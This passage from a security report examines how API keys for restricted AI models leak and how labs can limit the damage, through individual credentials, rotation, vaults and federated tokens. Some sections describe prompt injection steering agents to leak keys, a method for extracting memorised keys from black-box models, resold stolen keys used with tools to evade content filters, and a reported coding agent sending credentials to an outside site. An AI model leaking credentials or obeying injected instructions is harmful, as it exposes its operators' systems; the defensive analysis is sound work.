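Keys also spread through ordinary teamwork. Someone pastes a key into a group chat so that a new colleague can start work, or adds it to a set-up guide. Every member of the chat can copy it, including people who join later. Copies may also end up in backups and exported archives, so deleting the message, like deleting code from GitHub, may not remove every copy.

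Keys can also leak through logs. Jones and Hardt advise developers not to put a token in a web address, because systems are very likely to log the whole address. An employee who can read the log can then use every token in it.

Some companies store secrets for their customers, which is usually safer than keeping them in a document but puts many keys in one place. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, which disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored for their hosted applications. The company advised affected users to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure does not establish that the intruders took or used every secret.

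### AI agents that handle secrets

AI agents add more places where a key can end up. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps, for example by running code or calling other services. It often needs credentials, and users often supply them by pasting a key into the conversation.

Kenney and colleagues describe five stages by which a key can be leaked or misused through an AI model. First, a user or developer puts the key where the model can read it. The system then copies the key into its conversation history, logs, long-term memory and any code the model writes. Next, the model discloses or misuses the key. The cause may be a simple error or prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The service then accepts the key and does whatever the key allows. Finally, if the key is long-lived, the attacker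 can keep using it after the conversation has ended.

Kenney and colleagues propose keeping the key away from the model. The agent names the service it wants to call, and a separate program, the vault, adds the key to the outgoing request. The vault adds it only to requests for that service's address, so an agent under an attacker's influence can't send the key elsewhere.

The researchers tested this design in September 2026 by running code inside a vault-protected agent environment and looking for the credential. A request to GitHub succeeded, which showed that the vault was supplying the credential. The code could not find the credential in its own settings or in the usual places on disk. Requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive did not expose it to those sites. All 16 checks passed.

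The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they chose the checks themselves. They did not test some plausible attacks, such as a service that redirects the agent's request to another address. The results therefore support the basic idea better than they support the product. One connection also failed, though it leaked nothing, because someone had set it up to send the key in the wrong part of the request.

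Kenney and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of the design, which is that an agent can still use a key it can't see. If the key allows an agent to delete files or query an unreleased model, an attacker who controls the agent's instructions can make it do either without learning the key. On the researchers' own 25-point priority scale, the vault lowered the score for a key in a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. The researchers assigned these scores by judgment rather than measurement, but the ordering is convincing.

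### Keys that language models remember

Language models learn from public code, some of which contains keys. A model can memorise a string that appears often or in a distinctive setting, and may later reproduce it.

*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an outsider can recover such keys from a commercial model that returns only text. A model asked to complete code with a missing key will often invent one, so the hard part is telling real keys from invented ones. The researchers send the model many variations of the standard code for calling a service. They keep the correctly formatted answers and use them to train a smaller model on their own computer. They can then generate many candidate keys with the smaller model without sending more requests to the original.

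A filter removes candidates that do not look random enough by measuring the entropy, or variety, of every run of eight characters. Eight different characters score 3 bits and eight identical ones score 0. The filter rejects a candidate OpenAI key if any run scores below 1.7. It also rejects a candidate in which the same four characters appear in sequence more than twice, because none of the real keys the researchers examined had such repetition.

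In controlled tests on models that the researchers had deliberately trained on 100 real keys from five providers, the method outperformed earlier ones by up to 57.1%. These tests measure how well an attacker can extract a memorised key, not how often commercial models memorise keys. Zhao and colleagues also recovered credentials, in masked form, from three deployed systems, including systems from OpenAI and Anthropic (Claude Code). This shows that deployed systems can leak credentials, but not how often they do.

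This is probably a minor route for a contractor's key. The key would have to enter a model's training data and still work when the finished model became available, usually months later, whereas a thief watching GitHub's feed could have the key within minutes. The route matters mainly for keys that nobody ever replaces, and the 12-month average that Demir and colleagues found suggests there are many of those.

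### What thieves do with model keys

Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 gives the clearest account of a business in stolen AI access. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In late July 2024, the company discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December.

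In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who it said lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members of their group collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources. In its amended complaint, Microsoft accuses one defendant of controlling stolen Azure keys and the code for a tool called "de3u". These are a plaintiff's allegations, although Microsoft also ran the service and could examine its own records of how the keys were used.

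In the alleged operation, creators built the tools, providers distributed them, and users generated the content, according to Information Security Buzz. The group made money by reselling access. Its users produced sexual images of people without their consent, and TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* mentions fake images of celebrities.

*Storm-2139*, an entry in the malware reference Malpedia, describes the group's use of reverse proxies, which are servers that receive requests and pass them on to another service. A reseller's proxy can add a stolen key to each customer's request and send back the model's answer. Customers never see the key, so they can't resell it or use it without paying. The reseller can also replace a revoked key with another stolen one without telling them. The Sora protesters' page passed on strangers' requests in a similar way,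 but for free.

Custom software also helped the group's customers get around Microsoft's content filters. A reseller with a contractor's key to a model without safeguards would not need such software.

Thieves can also use a key to learn about the company that issued it. Caturegli warned that xAI's private models might reveal details of internal work at Musk's companies, because they were probably trained on proprietary data. This is plausible, since anyone with the key could query the models for as long as it worked. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, suggested that an attacker might also alter a model or plant code in a company's software. Nothing in the reporting on xAI shows that the leaked key allowed either. GitGuardian found that the key could query models, and queries do not change a model's weights.

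Resale would be especially damaging if the model were under restricted release. A reseller's customers would have less reason than the Discord group to avoid hacking tasks, because they would not be risking their own key. Some might also be paying for the abilities that led the lab to restrict the model.

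## Shared accounts and the loss of accountability

When a lab discovers that someone has misused a key, it has to work out who did it. A shared account (one login or key that several people use) can unintentionally hide a user just as well as a reseller that deliberately hides its customers.

### Identification, accountability and non-repudiation

Identification means linking a request to an account or a person. A lab can identify a vendor from the key used in a request, but accountability requires tracing the request to the one person responsible for it.

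Non-repudiation requires evidence so strong that a person can't credibly deny an action. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards institute NIST, includes a definition that calls for "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting for one, did something. It suggests digital signatures as one method.

An API key doesn't meet that standard even if the lab issued it to one person, because anyone who copies it can make requests in that person's name. A signature made with a private key on the person's own device is better evidence, but even that is hard to call "irrefutable" because the person could still blame malware on the device.

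When contractors share an account, the lab can trace a request to the group but not to the person who made it. Each member can deny a request by saying that someone else made it, so the lab loses both individual accountability and non-repudiation.

### Twelve testers and one key

Suppose twelve people at a vendor share one API key to test an unreleased model's hacking ability. The lab has forbidden them to ask for attacks on real companies, but at 2:14 one morning the server receives a request for one.

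When twelve testers share an API key, the lab's log shows the time, key and model for each request, but not who sent it. If someone misuses the key, the suspects are the twelve testers, anyone they gave it to and anyone who stole it. Even if the key never left the team and no other evidence distinguishes the testers, each has only a one in twelve chance of being responsible. Timesheets or network addresses might narrow the search, but they can also implicate the wrong person.

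When one of twelve contractors misuses a shared key, revoking it cuts off all twelve. If the vendor takes a day to issue a new key, the eleven who did nothing wrong each lose a day's work, which gives the lab a reason to hesitate. The new key then goes to the same team, including the culprit, unless investigators have worked out who misused the old one.

Every departure also calls for a new key, because the person leaving may have a copy. NIST tells organisations to change shared credentials whenever somebody leaves the group. If four testers leave in a year and the vendor replaces each of them, it has to deliver a new key to twelve people four times. The key could end up in a group chat during any of those 48 deliveries.

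If each of the twelve testers has a separate key, the log shows which tester's key was used for a request, and the lab can revoke that key while the other eleven testers carry on working. The tester may have made the request, lent the key or lost it, but the lab knows whom to ask. When a tester leaves, the vendor disables that person's key and issues a new one to the replacement.

| | One shared key | Twelve separate keys |
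|---|---|---|
| Suspects after a forbidden request | Twelve testers, plus anyone who obtained the key | One tester, plus anyone who obtained that key |
| Testers who lose access after a revocation | 12 | 1 |
| People who need a new key when one tester is replaced | 12 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one leak in a year | 22% | 22% |

The last row assumes that each tester independently has a 2% chance of leaking a key in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among the twelve is therefore 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%, in both arrangements. With separate keys, however, the lab can trace a leak to its source and stop it easily. This also protects the other eleven testers, who might otherwise lose their jobs because their employer could not tell who was responsible.

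Anthropic may have faced the harder version of this problem in April 2026. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) repeats the claim that the Mythos Preview incident involved shared accounts, but it too retells Bloomberg's article and adds no independent support.

### The argument against shared accounts

The case for giving each person a separate credential rests on four premises:

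1. A lab that gives outsiders a restricted model needs to be able to trace a harmful request to a responsible person.
2. It can't do this if several people use one credential.
3. It can do this if each person has their own.
4. Individual credentials cost less than the loss of accountability.

If all four are true, labs should not let people share accounts for restricted models. Each premise faces a reasonable objection.

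### Testers who do not want the lab to know their names

An outside evaluator may have to criticise the lab's product and may later want a job there, so they may prefer an account that doesn't identify them. A lab that knew which account belonged to a well-known critic could also watch that account more closely. Data workers may dislike having a large company record everything they type. NIST warns that identities in logs can enable "tracking and profiling of individuals".

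But a lab can trace a request without knowing every tester's name in advance. NIST describes pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, random labels that each stand for one person at one service. The vendor in the example could give a tester the label "t-7f3a" and keep a private table linking labels to names. The lab could then limit or block t-7f3a without learning the tester's name. If the same person also worked on a rival lab's model, the vendor would use a different label there, so the two labs could not easily combine their records on that person. After serious misuse, the vendor would look up the name, and its contract could specify when it must disclose that name.

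This arrangement makes accountability depend on the vendor's table. A vendor could lose the table, or refuse to open it to protect a valuable worker. It could also give a departed tester's label to a successor, so that old requests appear to come from the wrong person. To address this, NIST tells organisations to block the reuse of identifiers for a set period. Despite these weaknesses, pseudonyms answer most of the objection, because the lab needs a reliable link to a person but can leave the name with someone else until it has a reason to ask.

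### Programs and vendor gateways

An automated evaluation might send 10,000 questions overnight. If it ran on one tester's personal key, the log would misleadingly list that tester as the author of every question. A service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, is the better choice, but it needs a named owner. The evaluation software should also record who starts each run so that the lab can trace the questions to a person.

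A vendor can also use one key for all its requests to the lab and still tell its workers apart by running a gateway, a server between the workers and the lab. Each worker signs in to the gateway with a personal login. The gateway checks that the worker is assigned to the model, adds the vendor's key and the worker's identifier to the request, and forwards it to the lab. In the earlier example of the lawyer, the vendor's server added only the key, so the lab could not tell one worker from another. With the identifier, the lab can ask the vendor about a single worker or block only that worker. Workers never handle the key, so they can't lend or publish it.

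The lab has to trust the identifiers, though. Anyone who steals the gateway's key can send requests directly to the lab with a false identifier or none. The lab can make this harder by accepting the key only from the gateway's network address, or by requiring the gateway to sign each identifier with a private key.

According to NIST, when requests pass from one company to another, often only the first system records the individual, and later systems record only that the request came from an authorised person. Passing the identity through every system can slow them down and weaken privacy. Recording less may be fine for ordinary business data, but with a restricted model the lab may notice misuse first and then have to wait for the vendor to explain it. The two companies also need to match their logs, which they can do by recording the same request number in both. Without that number, if the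 vendor sends 300 requests a minute and the logs share only the minute, each suspicious request has 300 possible matches.

When twelve people each have a copy of the same key, the lab cannot trace a request to the person who made it. Routing their requests through a gateway that identifies each user can restore most of that traceability, even though they still share a credential.

### Fast-changing staff

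Data vendors may hire hundreds of experts for one project and let them go weeks later. Creating and deleting a credential for each expert by hand is tedious, and a busy administrator will forget some, so a shared key looks much simpler.

High turnover makes a shared key harder to manage safely. If ten of a hundred workers leave every week, a vendor that uses individual credentials only has to disable those ten. A vendor that uses a shared key has to replace it for everyone who remains at least weekly, or accept that a growing number of former workers can still use the model. Most vendors would probably accept the risk, because changing the key interrupts everybody's work.

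A vendor already has to keep a list of current workers to pay them, and it can link access to that list so that removing someone from the project also disables their login. A small evaluator may not have the software for this, but it has fewer people to track. Automating individual access is therefore a better response to its cost than giving it up.

### Keys that people lend

A contractor with a personal key can still give it to a colleague. The colleague's requests will then appear in the log under the contractor's name, so individual credentials don't guarantee that the lab can identify the user.

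Individual keys give a contractor a reason to refuse when a colleague asks to borrow one. If the colleague misuses the key, the lab will go to the contractor first, and the contractor will have to explain why they lent it. Someone who passes on a team's shared key runs much less risk. Tying credentials to a device also makes lending harder, since the colleague would need the device as well.

Traceability deters only people who want to avoid blame. The artists who opened Sora to the public in 2024 did so in protest, so being traceable would hardly have stopped them.

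### What the standards require

Security standards generally discourage shared accounts without banning them. Under NIST's control AC-2(9), organisations should "only permit the use of shared and group accounts that meet" conditions they have defined. Before permitting them, organisations should consider "the increased risk due to the lack of accountability". Since each organisation writes its own conditions, a lax organisation could comply without changing much.

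FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, requires providers that use shared accounts to define the need for them and justify in writing why they are necessary, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-2(9) Account Management*, an unofficial copy of the control.

NIST's IA-2(5) does more for accountability because it requires people who share an account to be "individually authenticated before granting access to the shared accounts or resources". A vendor gateway with personal logins meets this requirement, but giving twelve testers copies of one key does not. However, IA-2(5) is an optional enhancement to the basic control, IA-2, which exempts the authorised use of group credentials. IA-2 also covers only employees and people with equivalent status, such as contractors and guest researchers. A separate control covers outside users, so a lab would have to decide which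 control applies to a vendor's workers. NIST's most recent listed update, in August 2025, did not change any of these provisions.

The payment card industry has moved from a ban to strict conditions. Bartels (2017), in *PCI Requirement 8.5*, quotes the older rule: "Do not use group, shared, or generic IDs, passwords, or other authentication methods." The current rule, requirement 8.2.2 of the industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, allows shared credentials as an exception. myctrl.tools lists six conditions:

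- The organisation prevents use except in exceptional circumstances.
- Use lasts only as long as those circumstances.
- The organisation documents a business reason.
- Management explicitly approves.
- Someone confirms the individual user's identity before granting access.
- The organisation can attribute every action to an individual user.

The rule covers all shared credentials, including those of non-administrators, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?*. Under the final two conditions, an organisation may share an account only if it can still tell the users apart. The twelve testers' arrangement would meet neither condition, and the convenience of one key for a permanent team would hardly count as an exceptional circumstance.

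Requirement 8.2.2 does not apply to user accounts on point-of-sale terminals that can access only one card number at a time. This exception makes sense because a cashier can do little damage through such an account. Someone with a key to an unreleased model without safeguards could do a great deal.

According to the audit firm Schellman, 8.2.2 also applies to a service account, which is an account meant for a program, if a person can log in with it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes two related risks in its 2025 top ten for non-human identities, the accounts and keys that programs use. The ninth is several programs reusing one identity, and the tenth is people using an identity meant for a program.

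NIST's catalogue is aimed mainly at federal systems, PCI DSS protects card data, and OWASP's list is advice. None of them was written for contractors' access to AI models, so a lab that wants a vendor to follow these rules has to put them in the contract.

### Rented and sold accounts

People who do data work online sometimes rent or sell their accounts. The new user may have failed the platform's screening or may live in a country where the platform does not hire. The account remains registered to one person, but it is used by someone the platform does not know, and several such people may take turns.

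Someone who rents out an account remains partly accountable, because they agreed to the platform's rules, broke them, and could lose the income if the platform finds out. Someone who sells an account after they have finished with the platform has much less to lose. If the seller registered under an invented name, the platform has nobody to hold accountable. A personal credential therefore creates accountability only if it belongs to a real person whom the vendor can reach and who has a reason to protect it.

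An intelligence service that wanted to use a lab's model could pay to rent the account of a worker who had already passed the vendor's hiring process, instead of getting its own agent through an interview. Identity checks at hiring would not catch this, because the worker's identity was genuine. The vendor would have to check again during the work, for example by asking for a face scan or a sign-in from a registered device. Even then, the worker could pass the check and hand over the open session. Labs depend on vendors to do these checks well, since vendors hold the workers' records and see them sign in.

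### An AI agent with a contractor's login

An individual account can also become a shared one when its owner lets an AI agent use it. *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation from 29 October 2026 into such a case. The credentials gave access to a Pentagon system rather than a lab's model, but the attribution problem is the same.

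According to WIRED's sources, a contractor working for Accenture connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a system used by several intelligence agencies. The system held sensitive but unclassified information. The contractor gave the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The credentials gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the normal login controls. The agent ran on the network for two months.

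The agent also appears to have sent credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had flagged that site as high risk because a flaw there could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. Defense Department staff and contractors must report security incidents within 72 hours, but WIRED's sources said Accenture did not initially report this one.

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations had been "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". It did not say who had investigated them, and the Defense Department declined to comment on its networks. The central allegations therefore rest on WIRED's sources.

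If this happened as reported, the contractor is accountable for giving the agent the login. But a log that records only the account name would not show whether the contractor typed a command, the agent chose it, or a hacker steered the agent into running it. If someone took the credentials from the website and signed in directly, the log would still show the contractor's name. Investigators would need to tell these cases apart to know whether to discipline a person, change how the agent works or look for an intruder. Some of the evidence would probably be in the contractor's personal Claude account, which neither Accenture nor the Pentagon controlled.

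Giving the agent a separate identity would help, because log entries could then show which agent had acted for which contractor. The organisation could also let the agent write code without making it an administrator, and disable the agent without locking out the contractor. In its basic control, NIST already asks organisations to link each user's unique identity to "processes acting on behalf of those users", and an agent fits that description.

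A lab could do the same for testers who use agents to question its models, but it would still need to stop testers from giving an agent their own credentials. A hardware key makes it harder to hand over a login, but an agent on the tester's computer may be able to use a session the tester has already opened. In that case the log would again show only the tester.

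## Limiting what a leaked key can do

A lab may never find out who leaked a key, but it can limit in advance what a thief can do with it. The lab can restrict the key to certain models and a certain amount of use, make it expire after a set time, accept it only from certain places, or make it work only on its owner's device. These limits work well against strangers who find or steal a key, but much less well against a contractor who has permission to use a model and chooses to share that access.

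### Which models, and how much use

For a restricted model, the most important limit is probably the per-model permission check, which would probably have stopped the Discord group. If the lab keeps a list of permitted models for each key, a new model isn't on any list at first, so contractors can't use it until an administrator adds it to their keys' lists.

A lab could instead let every key use every model except those an administrator has blocked. Omissions are then harder to catch, because a tester will soon complain about a model missing from their allowed list, but nobody complains about one missing from a block list. The first person to notice may be someone who was looking for it. The xAI key that leaked in July 2025 worked with a model only four days old, so it probably covered new models automatically.

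A vendor can also divide its work among several keys. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, which covers the keys that encrypt and sign data, generally requires a separate key for each purpose, partly because this limits the damage when one leaks. A vendor could do the same with API keys, using one for grading ordinary answers and another for testing a model without safeguards. If the grading key leaked, it would not give access to the model without safeguards.

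OpenAI and Anthropic already let customers restrict a program through its service account. At OpenAI, the account sets the program's permissions and the projects it can use, according to *OpenAI Workload Identity Federation*, a guide from Defakto, a company that supplies identities for programs. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes tokens limited to the roles of their service account. The administrator decides how strict these limits are, so a vendor that gives every service account the broadest role gets separate names in its log but no narrower access.

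Spending limits reduce the cost of a theft. The thief who used METR's key ran up about $600,000 in three weeks. A limit of $2,000 a day would have kept the total to about $42,000. But evaluators use models unevenly and may need to spend $20,000 in one night, then almost nothing for a week. They could keep a low daily limit and ask the lab to raise it for planned tests. A thief could also use up the daily limit and leave the evaluator unable to work, although that would make the theft obvious.

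Rate limits, which cap the number of requests per minute, are more useful against someone copying a model's outputs in bulk. A competitor that wanted a million answers for distillation would need about 12 days at 60 requests a minute, but 139 days at five. Five a minute is plenty for a person typing questions, but an automated evaluation needs more, which is another reason to run it under its own service account.

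Neither kind of limit helps much when a thief needs only a few answers. Someone who wants one working attack on a piece of software may get it in an afternoon of ordinary-looking use. Model lists have a similar gap, because testers assigned to a dangerous model must have keys that work with it, and a thief would want those keys most.

### How much time rotation saves

Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and disabling the old one, on a schedule or after an event. If a vendor rotates a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for an average of 45 days, half the rotation interval, if nobody notices the theft.

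Now suppose someone finds the leak after d days, where d is no greater than T, and the lab revokes the key immediately. The thief loses access at the next rotation or on discovery, whichever comes first. The chance that rotation comes first is d/T, and in those cases the thief has had d/2 days on average. In the remaining cases the thief has had the full d days. The mean exposure is therefore:

(d/T)(d/2) + (1 − d/T)d = d − d²/(2T)

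If a lab rotates keys every 90 days and a leak takes ten days to find, a leaked key stays usable for about 9.4 days on average, roughly half a day less than without rotation.

| Time between rotations | Mean exposure if nobody notices | Mean exposure if the lab revokes the key after 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 9.9 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 9.4 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 8.3 days |
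| 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Rotation matters most when nobody is likely to notice a leak. If a vendor notices a leak after d days and rotates keys every T days, where T is at least d, rotation shortens the exposure by an average fraction of d/(2T). A vendor that takes ten days to find a leak therefore has to rotate every ten days to halve the exposure. The thief who stole METR's key had about 21 days to use it. If the thief had copied the key once, at a random moment, and spent at a steady rate, rotating every 90 days would have reduced the average loss from $600,000 to about $530,000, and rotating daily would have reduced it to about $14,000.

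These figures assume that a leak is equally likely at any time. But a key may be most at risk when it is handed over, because people paste it into messages and set-up guides. Suppose twelve testers each receive a key by hand, and one handover in a thousand leaks it. Rotating four times a year means 48 handovers and an average of 0.048 leaks. If each leak lasts ten days before someone finds it, keys are exposed for about half a day a year. Weekly rotation means 624 handovers and an average of 0.62 leaks. Each leak lasts only seven days, because the key is then replaced, but total exposure rises to 4.4 days a year, about nine times as much.

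The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, but NIST warns that changing keys more often "might actually increase the risk of key exposure" where people distribute them by hand and make mistakes. It suggests that fewer, carefully controlled handovers can be safer than frequent, careless ones.

### When the leaker gets the new key

The arithmetic also holds only if the thief can't get the replacement key. A contractor who is deliberately sharing access will receive each new key along with everybody else on the project. If the contractor shares access with friends for 60 days before anyone finds out, a vendor that rotates weekly will issue about eight new keys in that time, and the friends will lose access only until the contractor forwards each one. The exposure lasts about 60 days whether the vendor rotates keys every week or every year.

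The same thing can happen without bad intent. Malware on a contractor's computer can read the new key as easily as the old one. A badly configured build tool that put the old key on a public web page will probably put the new one there too. In each case, the vendor has to fix the source of the leak before a new key will help. If a person leaked the key, the vendor has to end that person's access, as it would for someone leaving the project.

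### Revoking a key quickly

A lab can revoke a key within seconds, but deciding whether to do it takes longer. The lab may not know which jobs depend on the key, and the vendor may ask for time to install a replacement. Some of the Amazon keys in the CISA leak kept working for 48 hours after the agency learned of the leak.

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (draft revision, December 2025) recommends a written recovery plan that names the people to notify and the people who will act, lists where every key is, and explains how to issue new ones. Someone should also check that every replacement has happened. Kenney and colleagues recommend keeping a similar inventory for each connection between an AI agent and an outside service, including its owner, permissions, expiry date and rotation method.

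Scheduled rotation prepares a vendor to replace a leaked key quickly. A vendor that replaces its keys every month knows which programs use them and has already found the ones that break. If this practice cut the delay in replacing a leaked key from 48 hours to one, it would reduce exposure by nearly two days, more than three times the direct reduction from the 90-day schedule in the ten-day example.

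In a routine replacement, a vendor can install the new key, leave both keys working for a day and then disable the old one, so that work isn't interrupted. After a leak, that overlap would give the thief another day of access. If the leaked key is for a model without safeguards, the lab should probably revoke it before installing a new one and accept the interruption. A short overlap might be reasonable for a key to a publicly sold model with a low spending limit.

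### Why passwords and keys have different rules

NIST appears to give opposite advice about passwords. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid the services they cover from making users change their passwords periodically. A service must force a change only if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

Forced password changes can make passwords easier to guess without reliably locking out a thief. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines Frequently Asked Questions*, written for an earlier edition of the guidelines, people who expect to change a password soon tend to pick a weaker one, and when the time comes they often alter the old one slightly, for example by increasing a number. A thief who has stolen "Harbour7" will naturally try "Harbour8".

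NIST says that cryptographic keys are generally more secure when they have a short cryptoperiod, which is the time an organisation allows a key to be in use. Replacing a key limits how long a thief can use it and how long attackers have to break into the place where it is stored. In a 2025 draft, NIST suggests a maximum of one or two years for a private key used to prove identity, and explains that such periods depend mainly on the risk that someone gets hold of the key, which is higher over two years than over one. NIST also calls an undetected compromise the worst kind, and replacing the key helps most in that case.

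The two sets of advice are compatible because a computer can generate a new key at random, so the key is unrelated to the old one and nobody has to remember it. Both documents also require action after a known compromise: the service must force a password change, and the organisation must stop treating the key as valid.

An API key falls somewhere between a password and a cryptographic key. The user sends it to the server in full, as with a password, but a computer generates it at random, so rotation doesn't make it weaker. The reasons for limiting a cryptographic key's exposure also apply to an API key, but the reasons about code-breaking mostly don't, because the program isn't using it to encrypt anything.

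NIST lists staff turnover, the number of copies of a key and the working environment among the factors that affect how long the key should last. A data vendor with hundreds of temporary workers on their own computers should therefore use short-lived keys. But NIST expects frequent changes to backfire when new keys are handed out manually on that scale, so the vendor needs a way to replace them automatically.

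### Tokens that programs renew themselves

Workload identity federation gives programs short-lived tokens in place of a stored key. Anthropic's developer tools renew the tokens automatically, so nobody has to copy a secret into a message or a settings file.

OpenAI checks the signature, issuer and intended recipient of a program's identity statement, according to its guide *GitHub Actions*, which covers programs that run on GitHub's automation service. A job on GitHub also needs a particular permission to request the statement. But someone allowed to change the job's code could make it send extra questions to the model, and these would pass every check. A vendor therefore needs to control who can edit the job as carefully as it would control a key.

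According to Defakto's guide, an OpenAI token expires no later than the identity statement that the program exchanged for it. Defakto's *Anthropic Claude Federation* describes an Anthropic option to accept each statement only once, so someone who finds a used statement in a log can't exchange it for another token.

Anthropic describes its federated token as a short-lived bearer token, so a thief can still use a copy until it expires. For a token that lasts an hour, the mean exposure is 30 minutes, down from 45 days. An intruder who stays inside the program's own environment can keep access for longer by requesting new tokens as the program does.

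Federation also does little good if the old keys still work. A developer may leave a static key in a forgotten script after moving everything else to tokens. *Your AI Agent Doesn't Need an API Key*, a post on the developer site DEV, reports that Anthropic customers can turn off API keys for a whole workspace. This setting is probably the most valuable one for a vendor that has finished the move, because it disables every forgotten key at once.

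Vertex AI, Google's service for selling access to models, accepts federated identities too. CrewAI, which runs AI agents for other companies, uses this to avoid storing its customers' Google keys. Its platform creates a short-lived identity token for the customer's organisation, which Google exchanges for access. But the platform keeps the key that signs those tokens, and anyone who stole it could probably impersonate many customers until they revoked their trust in the platform. Because this one key is more valuable than each of the keys it replaces, the arrangement improves security only if CrewAI protects it well.

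Other options suit people and apps better. OpenAI lets customers connect Codex, its programming agent, to either a user or a service account in their ChatGPT workspace. Anthropic offers App Attest for iPhone and Mac apps, which gives short-lived tokens to genuine copies of an app the customer has registered. That would stop a thief from using a modified copy of a vendor's testing app to get tokens, but it would not identify the tester using the app.

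A vendor can also set up temporary keys for its own staff. *short lived key*, a project on a programmer's personal site, describes a server where users sign in through Google. If a user is on the approved list, the server creates a new OpenAI service account and a key for it. A separate process regularly deletes expired keys.

This gives each person a key without any manual handover, but the keys keep working if the deletion process crashes. A token with a built-in expiry fails more safely, because the lab's server rejects it at expiry even if the vendor's software has stopped. Creating the accounts also requires a powerful management key, and a thief who took it could make new keys faster than the process deletes them.

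### Accepting a key only from certain places

An allow-list restricts a key to certain network addresses, and the lab's server rejects requests from any other address. A thief who copies a key from GitHub and tries it at home gets an error, even though the key is valid. This works well for a vendor that sends all its requests through one gateway, since the list then needs only the gateway's address.

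Restricting a key to known addresses works less well for people at home, whose internet providers may change their addresses. The vendor can have them connect through a private network first, as METR does, so that their requests all leave from a known address. If the vendor rents computers from a cloud provider, allowing that provider's whole range of addresses is risky, because a thief could rent a computer in the same range for a few dollars.

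Allow-lists also can't stop misuse that comes from an approved address. While a contractor is connected to the vendor's network, they can pass along questions from friends, and malware on their computer can send its own requests.

A lab can go further by having outsiders work on computers it controls, either in its offices or through a remote desktop. The credentials then stay on the lab's machines, so the outsiders have no key to leak. METR staff now work this way on Anthropic's equipment, although their access also serves other purposes.

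Having contractors work in the lab's offices or through a remote desktop makes bulk copying much harder. If the lab blocks file transfers and copying text, anyone stealing answers has to photograph the screen or type them out. Typing at 40 words a minute yields 2,400 words an hour, while a program with an API key could collect that much in seconds. These restrictions do not protect a short, valuable answer, such as the description of one software flaw. It would also be hard to fit tens of thousands of data workers in a lab's offices, so a remote desktop is the realistic option for them, but a worker can still let someone else sit at the screen.

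### Testing a vault

A vault keeps a key away from an AI agent and sends it only to an approved address. In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested a vault in two experiments, one connecting the agent's code to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. Before starting, they wrote down the result they expected from each check. Along with requests that should not carry a key, they included one that should succeed, because otherwise an environment with no internet connection would have looked secure.

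The code found no key in its 20 environment variables, the named settings where programs often keep keys. It also checked for 12 files that commonly hold credentials, and none existed. Finally, the code built a GitHub request and inspected it before sending. The request contained no key, which suggests that the vault adds the key after the request leaves the program.

The researchers also tested requests to other destinations. While the GitHub connection was active, they asked OpenAI's service for a list of its models. OpenAI refused the request because it carried no credential, which shows that the vault had not attached GitHub's key. The code also tried the internal addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds give credentials to the computers they host. Both attempts timed out after six seconds. If they had worked, an attacker could have bypassed the vault and used the computer's own cloud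 identity.

The connection to FRED failed because FRED expects the key in the web address instead of a header. Fixing the connection would mean putting the key in the address, where other systems may log it, so a vault can't fully remove the risk created by a service's design.

This was a small test of one product on one day. A timeout shows only that an address was out of reach during the test. The researchers searched for common credential formats, so they might have missed a key in an unusual format. They also did not check how the vault encrypts its keys, whether it keeps different customers' keys apart or whether its logs are complete. A company that stores keys for many customers would need to answer those questions before a lab could rely on it.

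Kenney and colleagues estimated that the vault would lower the score for reuse of a stolen long-lived token from 20 to 8 on their 25-point scale, and the score for prompt injection from 25 to 12. They suggest running an established set of prompt injection attacks against a system with a vault. That would replace the prompt injection estimate with a measurement and be more informative than another search for hidden keys.

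### Logins tied to a device

The remaining approach is to make a credential useless to anyone but its holder. NIST's identity guidelines describe three levels of assurance for logins. The highest requires a private key that can't be exported from the device, a second check such as a password or fingerprint, and resistance to phishing. A thief who used a fake website to steal a contractor's password would still need the device.

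NIST excludes passkeys that sync between devices from this level. A passkey is a private key that replaces a password, and syncing copies it to the user's other phones and computers. This helps when someone loses a phone, but it may also put a passkey for a restricted model on a family tablet or another computer the vendor doesn't know about.

At the highest level, users must log in again at least every 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending a session after 15 minutes without activity. A session, like an API key, is usually a bearer credential, so a thief who steals it can use it even if the original login was secure. A stolen session would last at most 12 hours without a new login, but an API key that the contractor created during the session could last much longer.

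### Mutual TLS, step by step

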